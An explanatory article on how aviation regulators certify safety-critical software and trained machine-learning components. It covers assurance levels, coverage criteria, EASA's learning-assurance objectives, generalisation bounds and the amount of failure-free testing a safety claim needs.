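# How safety-critical certification evaluates machine-learning components, and when testing can stop

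## How is a safety-critical system certified?

Certification, which some regulators call approval, licensing or authorisation, is an authority's formal finding that a product meets its safety requirements. Airliners, reactor protection systems and many medical devices need it before they enter service. The evidence builds up in stages over years, and each stage has an acceptance criterion, the result the evidence must reach to pass that stage. Engineers developed these methods for hardware and hand-written software. Some products now contain a trained component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting a machine-learning model to data. Regulators have to decide how much of the older practice applies to these components and when testing them may stop.

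Civil aviation has documented its certification process in unusual detail, and one example can illustrate most of it. Suppose an airliner has a function that monitors the runway during the approach and sounds a warning in the cockpit when a vehicle, an animal or another aircraft is in the way. Software determines when to warn, using data from a radar and a camera.

### Who applies and who decides

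The company that designs the aircraft applies for a type certificate, which approves the design. A different company that wants to add the runway warning to an existing type applies for a supplemental type certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides on applications in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides on them in the European Union. The burden of proof is on the applicant. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the whole regulatory system as "reliant on the system designer assuming responsibility for their design".

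Most of the detailed rules are guidance, and an applicant may propose another method, though few have much reason to. EASA's guidance on aircraft software, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), requires that an alternative method give an equivalent level of software safety and that the agency approve it.

The FAA assesses software mainly by sampling, according to its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018). Its engineers might pick one requirement and follow it through the design, the code and the test procedure to the recorded result. The agency also delegates reviews to designees, who are outside engineers authorised to act for it. An earlier version of the order (FAA, 2003), since replaced, noted that designees work directly with or for the software developer. This saves the agency a great deal of work, but some reviewers are then close to the people they assess. The 2003 order partly compensated with a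 scoring sheet that increased the FAA's own involvement for dangerous functions, inexperienced applicants and new technology.

Two words recur at every stage, and people outside the field often swap them. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) defines validation as determining that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification as evaluating whether the implementation meets them. Suppose one requirement is that the function must detect any object at least a metre high. Verification asks whether it does. Validation asks whether a metre was the right figure, given that a smaller piece of debris can wreck a tyre. A product can pass the first and fail the second. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for something else again, the checking of a model on held-out data during development.)

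### From hazard to assurance level

Work on the runway warning starts with a functional hazard assessment. For each function, engineers ask how it could go wrong and what would happen if it did. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, places this step early and bases it on what the function does, regardless of how it will be built.

The runway warning can fail in at least three ways. It can stay silent when something is on the runway, warn of an object that is not there, or stop working with no indication to the crew, who keep relying on it. The FAA has guidance on a similar kind of warning, the alerts pilots get when equipment fails. Under this guidance, applicants should treat the loss of such an alert as a failure condition in its own right, of major severity unless they can show otherwise, and should also assess nuisance alerts.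 The same reasoning applies to the runway warning. A false alarm can cause a crew to climb unnecessarily, and after several false alarms the crew may ignore a true one.

How severe a failure is depends on what else protects the aircraft. In clear weather, two pilots are watching the runway and a controller is keeping it free, so other protections remain if the warning is lost. During an automatic landing in fog, nobody on board may see the obstacle. The FAA expects applicants to count bad weather as an intensifying factor, and if the operation depended on the warning, a silent failure could kill people. A failure of the same software could therefore be classified as major in one use and catastrophic in another. These classifications are illustrative, and a real applicant would agree on them with the authority early in the process.

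Each class has a limit on how often the failure condition may occur and an assurance level, which sets how rigorously developers must work.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
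| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra workload | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

Engineers calculate the probability as an average, dividing the number of times they predict the condition will occur over the whole life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, accumulates 75 million hours. Over those hours, a condition at the major limit would occur about 750 times, and one at the hazardous limit seven or eight times. The expected number at the catastrophic limit is 0.075, so such a condition will probably never occur in that fleet.

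According to the FAA, the one-in-a-billion figure dates from the 1960s, when British officials working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a combined rate of one per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours. The FAA still uses this figure but says it is not a target for accident rates. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. No single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability, so a runway warning that a landing in fog depended on would need at least two independent channels.

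All these figures apply to failures, such as a radar transmitter burning out, and manufacturers have data on how often parts break. The FAA classes a programming mistake as an error, its term for a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Its definition of failure excludes errors, although an error may cause a failure. Software does not wear out, so a wrong comparison in the code is there from the first flight and produces the wrong answer whenever the triggering inputs occur.

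Engineers can find such mistakes in simple equipment by testing everything it can do, but this soon becomes impractical as equipment grows more complex. A function with 64 on/off inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input combinations, and a test rig running a million a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. For complex systems the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors. The rigour of this work is graded from A to E according to the severity of the possible effects. The link between Level A work and a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ rests on a judgement that the most dangerous functions deserve the most careful work, not on a calculation.

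### Down and up the V

Engineers usually draw the development process as a V. The left arm runs from the aircraft's requirements down to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests of larger and larger assemblies. ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems, while DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA, covers the software. EASA accepts ARP4754's European equivalent, ED-79B. The first edition of DO-178 dates from 1981 and the current one from 2011, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*.

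The left arm starts at the top with an aircraft requirement that the crew must learn of an obstacle in time to abandon the landing. Engineers turn this into system requirements, perhaps that the system must detect an object a metre high at two kilometres and warn within one second. They assign part of this to the radar and camera and part to the software. The software team writes high-level requirements for its share, then low-level requirements detailed enough to code from directly, and then the code. Every item links to the one above it, so a reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to the code that fulfils it.

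Some requirements add behaviour beyond what the higher levels specify. EASA calls these derived requirements. For example, the software team may decide that an object must persist for half a second before the warning sounds, because the camera flickers. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 35 metres in that time, so the team has to pass the requirement back to the engineers who assess safety, and they may refuse it.

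On the right arm, testers first check the software against its low-level and high-level requirements. They then test the equipment, including its resistance to heat, vibration and electrical interference, followed by the whole system, and finally the aircraft on the ground and in flight. Before any test that counts towards certification, the FAA requires a conformity inspection, because a good result might otherwise belong to a different version of the product. Inspectors check that the software came from the controlled library and was built with the approved instructions, that the unit contains the right version, and that the test set-up matches the approved plan.

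The FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024) notes that a trained component's behaviour is difficult to trace to low-level requirements. This breaks the chain of traceability near the bottom of the V-model.

### Four reviews of the software

The authority starts reviewing software before it is finished. The FAA's 2003 order set out four reviews, which the industry calls stages of involvement. At each one, a reviewer can record a finding, meaning a failure to show compliance with a DO-178 objective. Larger technical disputes go into issue papers, which the applicant and the authority must resolve before certification.

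The planning review takes place once most of the plans and standards are complete. Reviewers check whether following the plans would satisfy every objective for the assigned level, and they re-examine the hazard assessment behind that level. If the applicant had graded the runway warning as major while intending it for landings in fog, the project would stall here, with little work wasted because the team would not yet have written much code.

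By the development review, the team should have finished a representative portion of its requirements, design and code, typically at least half. Reviewers follow the links between them and record a finding for any code that serves no requirement and any requirement that no code fulfils. If nobody had told the safety engineers about the half-second delay, it would come up here.

The verification review takes place once at least half of the verification and test data exist. Reviewers examine the test cases and results, how the test environment is controlled, and whether the testing will reach the coverage required for the level. A project can stall at this review because its tests pass but miss part of the code, or because nobody can say which version of the software produced a given result.

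The final review follows the last build. All the records must be complete and under control, and someone must have confirmed that they describe the software to be installed. The applicant should also have dealt with every remaining problem report, action item and certification issue.

The FAA no longer prescribes this sequence. Its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) deleted the detailed text "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews", and under the 2018 version the number of reviews, "if any", depends on the assurance level, the novelty of the design and the applicant's experience. The practice has continued, at least in part. *DO-178C* (2022), a guide from Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, still takes developers through the numbered stages.

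### When testing counts as complete

Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. For testing, this means that every requirement has tests, the software passes them, and together they exercise the code as thoroughly as the level requires. The applicant should also have resolved each open problem or justified leaving it, for instance by showing that a misspelt entry in a maintenance log cannot affect safety.

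The second condition concerns structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests have exercised. Level D has no structural coverage requirement. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also drive every decision to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

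Suppose the software sounds the warning when this expression is true:

*aircraft below 500 feet* AND (*radar detects an object* OR *camera detects an object*)

Three conditions have eight combinations of true and false. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Below 500 feet | Radar detects | Camera detects | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Sounds |
| 2 | False | True | False | Silent |
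| 3 | True | False | False | Silent |
| 4 | True | False | True | Sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the aircraft's height, and the outcome changes, so height affects the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the radar, and tests 3 and 4 for the camera. Level C would have required only test 1, which runs the line that sounds the warning, and Level B only tests 1 and 3. Neither of those smaller sets tests whether the camera affects the outcome. MC/DC needs far fewer tests than exhaustive testing as the number of conditions grows. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as eleven tests.

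Engineers derive the tests from the requirements but measure this coverage on the code, so the tests and the coverage figure catch different mistakes. If the programmer forgot the camera condition, coverage could still reach 100 per cent because the code would have no camera condition to exercise. However, the test for the requirement that the camera alone must trigger a warning would fail. If the programmer instead added a condition that no requirement called for, every test might pass, but the gap in coverage would reveal the extra condition.

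Together, the three conditions form a stopping rule, which fixes in advance when testing ends and with what verdict. The rule does not include a measured failure rate. Nobody runs the runway software for a set number of hours and counts how often it fails, and for the rarest failures this would take impossibly long. Meeting the rule shows the authority that the team looked for errors thoroughly and in the prescribed way, but the authority can only infer how many errors remain.

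The best support for that inference is experience. The FAA keeps its guidance on the grounds that safety in service has remained acceptable. This record is strong evidence for the whole package, which includes backup systems, failure analysis and trained crews, but much weaker evidence for any one part. It also comes mostly from software in which every line traces to a written requirement.

### What an approval covers

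An approval holds for a stated use, including an operating domain, which is the range of conditions in which a system or component is meant to work. For the runway warning, the domain might be paved runways free of snow, by day or night, with visibility above some minimum. If the function includes a trained component, the approval would also normally depend on the model being frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change in service. The FAA calls this "learned" AI and distinguishes it from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation.

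In several industries, the applicant gathers the whole justification into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the runway warning would start with the claim that landings with it are acceptably safe, divide that into claims about each hazard, and attach test results and analyses to each claim. Applicants for airliner certification submit much the same material in separate documents, mainly the system safety assessment and a summary of the software work.

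Monitoring continues after certification. Some failures stay hidden until someone checks for them, and where the safety calculation assumes regular checks, the FAA makes them a binding part of the aircraft's maintenance programme. Operators report faults, and when an unsafe condition is found, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally enforceable order to correct it. According to the FAA, a company that wants to reuse the runway warning software in another aircraft must first examine its service history and plan how to resolve any deficiency that could affect safety in the new installation.

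## How would aviation authorities evaluate a trained component?

The chain of traceability breaks at a trained component because nobody writes the numbers that determine its behaviour. Suppose the camera in the runway warning feeds a neural network, a program that multiplies its inputs by a large set of stored numbers, called weights, and passes the results through several layers to reach an answer. A training program adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's answers match the labels on a large collection of images. A reviewer can find the lines of hand-written code that serve the requirement to detect objects a metre high, but cannot trace that requirement to particular weights, because nearly all of them help both to detect a fuel truck and to ignore a shadow.

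Structural coverage also loses its value, though less obviously. The code that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, with few branches. One image executes almost every line, and a few more will exercise both outcomes of the remaining decisions. A team could therefore reach full coverage, perhaps even to the Level A standard, with a handful of images. If someone then replaced every weight with a random number, the network could no longer distinguish objects, but the same tests would cover about as much code.

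Two standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. The committee's statement of concerns, *SAE AIR6988*, compared the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware with the usual way of developing machine learning, and outlined what a new standard would need. The FAA says the difficulty arises because conventional techniques rely on the assumption that a designer can explain every aspect of the design.

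EASA's method is called learning assurance. Requirements still govern the system as a whole. Below that level, the applicant has to show that engineers found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model generalises and is robust. A model generalises if it performs about as well on new data as it did during development. It is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably in adverse conditions.

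### From a V to a W

EASA set out the method in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, and published the second issue in March 2024. The conventional V-shaped development process becomes a W because the applicant verifies the model twice. The first V runs from requirements and data to a trained model that passes its tests on the developers' computers. The second runs from that model to the version installed in the aircraft, which must also pass its tests. The conventional hardware and software around the model follow the ordinary V in parallel.

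*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) takes a real model through much of this process. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, built a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight from flight data recorded at take-off. Helicopters have no sensor for their own weight, so operators rely on a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and help engineers calculate how much life remains in mechanical parts. The team assumed that a safety assessment would assign the model Level C. The work is a demonstration, and the model has not yet been certified.

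### Requirements and data

The applicant begins with a plan for learning assurance, then writes the requirements for the trained component and defines its operating domain. This domain is more detailed than that of the whole system. For a camera, it might include image brightness and the blur that vibration causes. Its ranges are often narrower than the system's, because the applicant may restrict the model to conditions in which it performs well enough. EASA suggests that the applicant could stop refining the domain once the model meets its performance requirements. This is reasonable as long as the aircraft can recognise when it has left the domain, but it allows a model that performs poorly in some conditions to pass if the applicant excludes them.

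Before the applicant leaves this stage, specialists in the surrounding system and in machine learning must check that the domain's parameters and ranges are correct and complete. The applicant must also pass derived requirements to the engineers who assess safety.

The helicopter model's domain consists of 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, each within fixed limits. The model receives 25 successive readings of all 14, taken twice a second. One derived requirement is that the component mark its output as invalid whenever an input falls outside the domain. No simple formula links the flight data to the weight, so the team could not write an accuracy requirement that specified the correct output for a given input, as a conventional one would. Instead, the team required the average error to be below 3 per cent of the maximum take-off weight and the estimates to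 account for more than 80 per cent of the variation in the true weight.

In the next stage, data management, the applicant collects, labels and prepares the data, then divides it into three sets. Engineers use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare candidate models during development. They hold back the test set for verification. To leave this stage, the applicant must show that all three sets meet written requirements for accuracy, origin, completeness, representativeness and independence.

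Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A data set is complete if it covers every part of the operating domain and representative if it contains conditions in the proportions in which they occur. If five landings in 10,000 take place in heavy rain at night, a representative sample of 10,000 will have about five of them, far too few to test the model in those conditions. One way to look for gaps is to divide each parameter into ranges and count the examples in every combination, but six parameters with ten ranges each already give a million combinations.

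EASA managed a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to find practical methods for such problems. The European Union funded it for two years, and EASA lists Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis as the participants. The project examined several tools. One compresses a data set into a two- or three-dimensional plot, where empty areas may indicate missing conditions, and another measures how closely the test data resemble the training data. No tool is sufficient alone, and EASA concluded from the results that engineers must assess the completeness of data case by case, using several methods and a great deal of expert judgement.

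For safety-related uses, EASA expects the test set to share no data point with the other two sets and, ideally, to come from real operations. These conditions could still be too weak for the runway camera, because consecutive frames from one approach are almost identical. If engineers put alternate frames into the training and test sets, no frame would appear twice, but the test would be far too easy. It would be better to separate the data by flight or by airport.

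### Training and the first verification

Before training starts, the applicant chooses a model type and learning algorithm, and sets acceptable levels for accuracy, stability and robustness. The applicant must also confirm that the model will not learn in service, because EASA does not yet accept models that do. Engineers then train the model, measure its performance on the validation set, adjust the settings and repeat until it performs as required. By the end, they have a record of the training and evidence that they can reproduce it.

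To verify the model, the applicant must show that it meets its requirements on the test set. The applicant must also show that small changes in the training data or a different random starting point would not have produced a very different model. Small disturbances in the input, such as sensor noise, must not change the output too much anywhere in the operating domain. Testers also test the model in fog and snow, on inputs from outside the domain, and on adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause errors. If the model fails and the engineers improve it, they may need a new test set.

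The helicopter team had 2,110 test samples. The last two rows of the table allow for the chance that these samples were unusually easy.

| Measure | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| Variation in true weight that the estimates account for | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| Average error, 99% confidence limit | Below 3.15% | Below 2.0% |
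| Variation accounted for, 99% confidence limit | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |

The team obtained the confidence limits by drawing 10,000 random resamples from their test errors and recalculating the statistics each time. They also calculated that they needed 1,811 samples to be 99 per cent confident that the average error across the whole domain lay within 5 per cent of the measured figure, roughly between 1.8 and 2.0 per cent. The test set had at least that many. Both calculations assume that future take-offs resemble those in the test set.

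These are good averages, but a model that was wrong by 1 per cent on 19 take-offs and by 19 per cent on the twentieth would also have an average error of 1.9 per cent. The second measure penalises large errors more heavily and might catch such an extreme case, but neither requirement limits the error on a single take-off. Single errors matter for terrain warnings because a warning system given too low a weight could overestimate how steeply the helicopter can climb.

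### Moving the model into the aircraft

The model that passes these tests is still in a format meant for training. Engineers freeze it, remove the parts that only training needs, and convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. At this stage, EASA allows only changes that leave the model's behaviour the same within agreed tolerances. Any other change, such as deleting weights to save memory, has to go back through the training stages. The resulting software also needs conventional development assurance, normally under DO-178C. EASA's existing hardware guidance does not account for the peculiarities of graphics processors, on which many neural networks run.

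The applicant then checks the converted model's performance, stability and robustness again. Testers run the requirements-based tests with the trained component on its real computer, and again with representative connections to the sensors and other equipment. The applicant then verifies the complete system by conventional methods.

The helicopter team set a stricter standard than EASA's, requiring the installed model to reproduce the trained model's output bit for bit. They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight passed. In the ninth, the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single instructions, which round the result once instead of twice. A stricter compiler setting fixed the mismatch. Because the outputs matched, the team could apply the accuracy results from the first V to the installed model.

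They also used a formal method, a mathematical proof about what a program can do, to show that no permitted input could make the calculation exceed the range of its number format. To make the proof possible, they replaced some of the network's internal functions with simpler ones that have fixed upper and lower limits. Valot and colleagues note that such a change can reduce accuracy and require further training. The proof covers every permitted input, which testing could not do, but it concerns only the arithmetic and does not show that the estimated weight is right.

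The team's treatment of traceability has a similar limit. They stored the weights in a data file, separate from the code that multiplies them. The code traces to requirements in the usual way, and a checksum confirms that the file is intact. But nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, so the team relies on the statistical tests to check the weights themselves.

### When verification counts as complete

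EASA's process ends with a step called "verification of verification", in which the applicant checks that the earlier checks were adequate. Objective LM-16 applies to the trained model. To meet it, the applicant confirms that:

- the test procedures were correct;
- the results were correct, with an explanation for every discrepancy;
- the tests and analyses covered all the requirements;
- the performance evaluation covered all pairs of operating-domain parameters, such as rain with darkness;
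- the stability checks covered the whole operating domain.

Objective IMP-12 requires the applicant to repeat the first four checks on the finished trained component. Objective DM-08 requires the applicant to return to the data and confirm that the test set covers the whole operating domain. The applicant can begin this work before the end of the project, since engineers are likely to repeat the earlier stages several times.

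Together, these objectives determine when testing of a trained component can stop. As in DO-178C, testers must cover every requirement and explain every discrepancy, but they measure coverage over operating conditions as well as code. The decision to stop also depends on a measured error rate, which is not part of the DO-178C rule. EASA leaves the applicant to define and document the acceptable rate for the particular use, so the strictness of the rule depends on the rate that the applicant proposes and the authority accepts.

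### What a generalisation bound can guarantee

One of EASA's objectives, LM-04, calls for a mathematical guarantee of how much worse a model might perform in service than in development. Models usually make fewer errors on their training data than on new data, because the training process fitted the weights to those examples. EASA defines the generalisation gap as the size of the difference:

G = | E_out − E_in |

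E_in is the error on the training data, and E_out is the expected error in operation. Since the training data are a random sample, they could be unrepresentative enough to break any limit on the gap between the two errors. A generalisation bound therefore limits the gap to less than some value ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ. If δ is 0.05, the bound holds with at least 95 per cent confidence.

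EASA's example of such a bound builds on work that the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971. It uses the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible a family of models is. If the family can reproduce every possible labelling of some set of 100,000 examples, even random labels, but cannot do this for any larger set, its VC dimension is 100,000. A very flexible family can fit its training data by memorising them, so a low training error proves less. For N training examples, the bound is:

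G < √{ [ d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ) ] / N }

For a VC dimension of 100,000, one million training examples and 95 per cent confidence, 2N/d is 20. Its natural logarithm is about 3.0, so the first term is about 300,000, while the second is only 3. Dividing their sum by one million gives 0.30, and the square root is about 0.55. If the model made errors on 2 per cent of its training images, the bound would guarantee only an error rate below 57 per cent on new ones. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question has an expected error rate of 50 per cent. Reducing the 0.55 to 0.01 would take about 12 billion training examples, and the VC dimension of a large image network can be far higher than 100,000.

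EASA studied such bounds with the company Daedalean and found that, for large networks, they are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data.

Independent test data give a much tighter result. Because these examples played no part in choosing the model, they work like an opinion poll, whose margin of error depends on the number of people asked and not on how complicated their opinions are. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the amount by which the true error rate exceeds the rate measured on n test examples:

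ε = √{ ln(1/δ) / (2n) }

With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is √(3.0 / 20,000), or about 0.012. A model with a 2 per cent error rate on the test set would therefore have a true error rate below about 3.2 per cent. The margin does not depend on how many weights the model has. EASA accepts this kind of bound as an alternative for now, though the applicant needs a large test set in addition to the training data.

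Neither bound is anywhere near the rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples. A margin of 10⁻⁹ would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Other calculations need fewer examples when the tests produce no errors, but they still require billions of independent ones.

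The units also differ. The bounds apply to single examples, and a camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. An error rate of 1 per cent would mean errors on 360 images an hour. The runway warning would combine many images with the radar data, so most of these errors would not cause a false or missing warning. But low sun can cause errors on a hundred images in a row, so engineers cannot treat the errors as independent and multiply their probabilities.

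Conventional Level A software has no measured failure rate either, but its traceable requirements and long service record are evidence that it is safe. A trained component has much less of this evidence, so the argument for its safety has to rely more on test results.

### How critical a function may be

EASA has responded by limiting what a trained component may do. It will initially accept supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, only at Level C or below. Its reasons are that there is little operating experience with its guidance and no agreed method yet of showing compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. The limit for unsupervised models, which look for patterns in unlabelled data, is Level D, partly because generalisation bounds are harder to provide. Applicants may not lower the level of items inside the trained component, although they sometimes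 can for conventional parts that back each other up.

Under these limits, the runway warning could use a neural network to assist pilots in clear weather. EASA would not currently accept the same network if a landing in fog depended on it, however well it performed in tests.

SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting an industry standard with similar limits, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft covers supervised models that do not adapt in service, up to Level C. The helicopter project's second model, which is designed to detect flight data unlike any in the training set, is outside the draft's scope because it is unsupervised.

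The FAA has no equivalent set of objectives. Under its roadmap, each designer develops methods for assuring the safety of a particular system and agrees them with the agency. The FAA values this flexibility but concedes that uncertainty about which methods it will accept is a barrier to adoption. It advises companies to begin with lower-risk uses and intends to adapt its methods with experience. A company with a novel design may prefer this case-by-case approach to a long list of objectives, but the next applicant has less to build on unless a common standard incorporates the results of earlier projects.

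### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA can make its concept paper, which is not itself a rule, binding on a particular project. It did so after applicants proposed neural networks for small aeroplanes. EASA's special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which adds requirements where the existing ones fall short, required applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper.

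EASA is developing general rules for AI in aviation. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act and proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the consultation had closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September.

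A second proposal will apply this general framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), but in September Ryan described it as still to come.

EASA is also revising the concept paper. It released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge; and what EASA calls Level 3 AI. The levels describe how much authority a system has and are separate from assurance levels A to E. At Level 1 the system assists a person who makes the decisions, at Level 2 it can act under a person's full oversight, and at Level 3 it has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not at all. In December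 2026, EASA still listed the document as a proposal.

ED-324 is behind schedule. EUROCAE opened the draft for comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. A companion report on reinforcement learning is targeted for June 2027. For now, an applicant in Europe has to work from the second issue of the concept paper, the draft standard and whatever the agency requires for the individual project.

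### Is the process too heavy or too weak?

An applicant could reasonably complain about the amount of work. The second issue of the concept paper is 283 pages long and has nearly 50 objectives for learning assurance alone, from the initial plan to the final checks. The code that runs the model must also meet the ordinary software objectives. A company that can solve the same problem with a hand-written algorithm avoids most of this work.

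In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the effort should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. The concept paper accordingly relaxes some objectives at lower assurance levels. For example, it might allow some overlap between the training and test data in a low-criticality application. This seems unwise, because overlap inflates the test results, and keeping the two sets apart takes little effort compared with collecting them.

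The opposite complaint is that an applicant can do all this work and still prove too little. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA admits that some may be impossible to meet with current technology. For instance, formal methods can so far show robustness only in small regions around particular inputs. When an applicant cannot fully meet the objectives, EASA expects further measures to reduce the remaining risk.

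The complaint about weak proof is the more serious one, and the limit at Level C is the best answer to it, because it keeps trained components out of functions whose failure rates nobody could demonstrate. Even at Level C, the guideline is about one major failure per 100,000 flight hours, and a test set of a few thousand take-offs cannot establish a rate close to that. Approval would have to depend partly on the rest of the aircraft, including an alert crew and a reliable way to reject inputs from outside the operating domain.

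Both authorities expect to learn from less critical uses whether they can relax the limits. Service experience will reveal common mistakes and faulty assumptions about the data. It will be less useful for rare failures or for conditions outside the approved domain. For example, years of reliable runway warnings in clear weather would be weak evidence about landings in fog.

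## How much failure-free testing does a safety claim need?

Rare failures are hard to measure because a good component produces so few of them. Even a test with no failures can support a claim about the failure rate, though, and a short formula gives that rate. The formula is older than machine learning and works for any component, provided that the component stays the same throughout the test, the testers decide in advance how long the test will run, and they draw its inputs at random from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use.

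### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a component fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The expected number of failures in t hours is λt. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare independent events, gives the probability of seeing none:

P(no failures) = e^(−λt)

If the failure rate is high, a long run without failures is unlikely. The testers choose a small probability α and make the test long enough that a component at the limit of the claim would pass with no more than that probability. Setting e^(−λt) equal to α and solving for t gives the required length:

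t = −ln(α) / λ

Here λ is the claimed failure rate and 1 − α is the confidence. For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the test must last three times the average interval between failures that the claim permits. For 99 per cent, it must last 4.6 times that interval.

The formula also works for equipment that acts only on demand, such as a reactor shutdown system. λ is then the probability of failure per demand, and t is the number of tests. A claim of one failure in 1,000 demands needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure.

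Road deaths are much rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they match this rate. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Large fleets can now cover such distances in service, but only after the decision to release them.

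For the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the test would last three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, the test would still take about 340 years.

Testers can also allow for one failure. The probability of seeing at most one is e^(−λt) × (1 + λt), which falls to 5 per cent when λt reaches 4.74. The test is then 58 per cent longer than a failure-free one.

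| Claim, at 95% confidence | No failures allowed | One failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 demands | About 3,000 tests | About 4,740 tests |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 435 million miles |
| One failure in a billion hours | 340,000 years | 540,000 years |

Good components are more likely to pass the longer test. A component that fails at a tenth of the claimed rate has a 74 per cent chance of passing the zero-failure test and a 92 per cent chance of passing the longer one. A component that fails at half the claimed rate has only a 22 per cent chance of passing the zero-failure test, so a manufacturer needs a component far better than the claim to be likely to pass. The testers must choose how many failures to allow before they start, because extending a test after a failure gives bad components another chance to pass.

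Ninety-five per cent confidence means that a component worse than the claim would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that a component that passes has a 95 per cent probability of being good enough. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 components, of which 10 practically never fail and 90 have failure rates just above the claimed limit. All 10 good ones pass, along with four or five of the others, so nearly a third of the components that pass are too unreliable.

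### The same formula on the road

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that a vehicle can create without any part malfunctioning, for instance when a camera misreads a shadow. One of its annexes contains a stopping distance, the distance a car must drive without the hazardous event before road testing can end. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, derive it for an automatic emergency brake that might brake when nothing is in the way:

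τ = −ln(α) / A

A is the highest acceptable rate of harm per kilometre and τ is the distance, so this is the zero-failure formula with kilometres in place of hours. In the standard's example, A comes from traffic statistics and equals the number of rear-end collisions in a year divided by the total distance driven. False braking must be no more frequent than those collisions. If human drivers had one rear-end collision every two million kilometres, the test would cover about six million kilometres.

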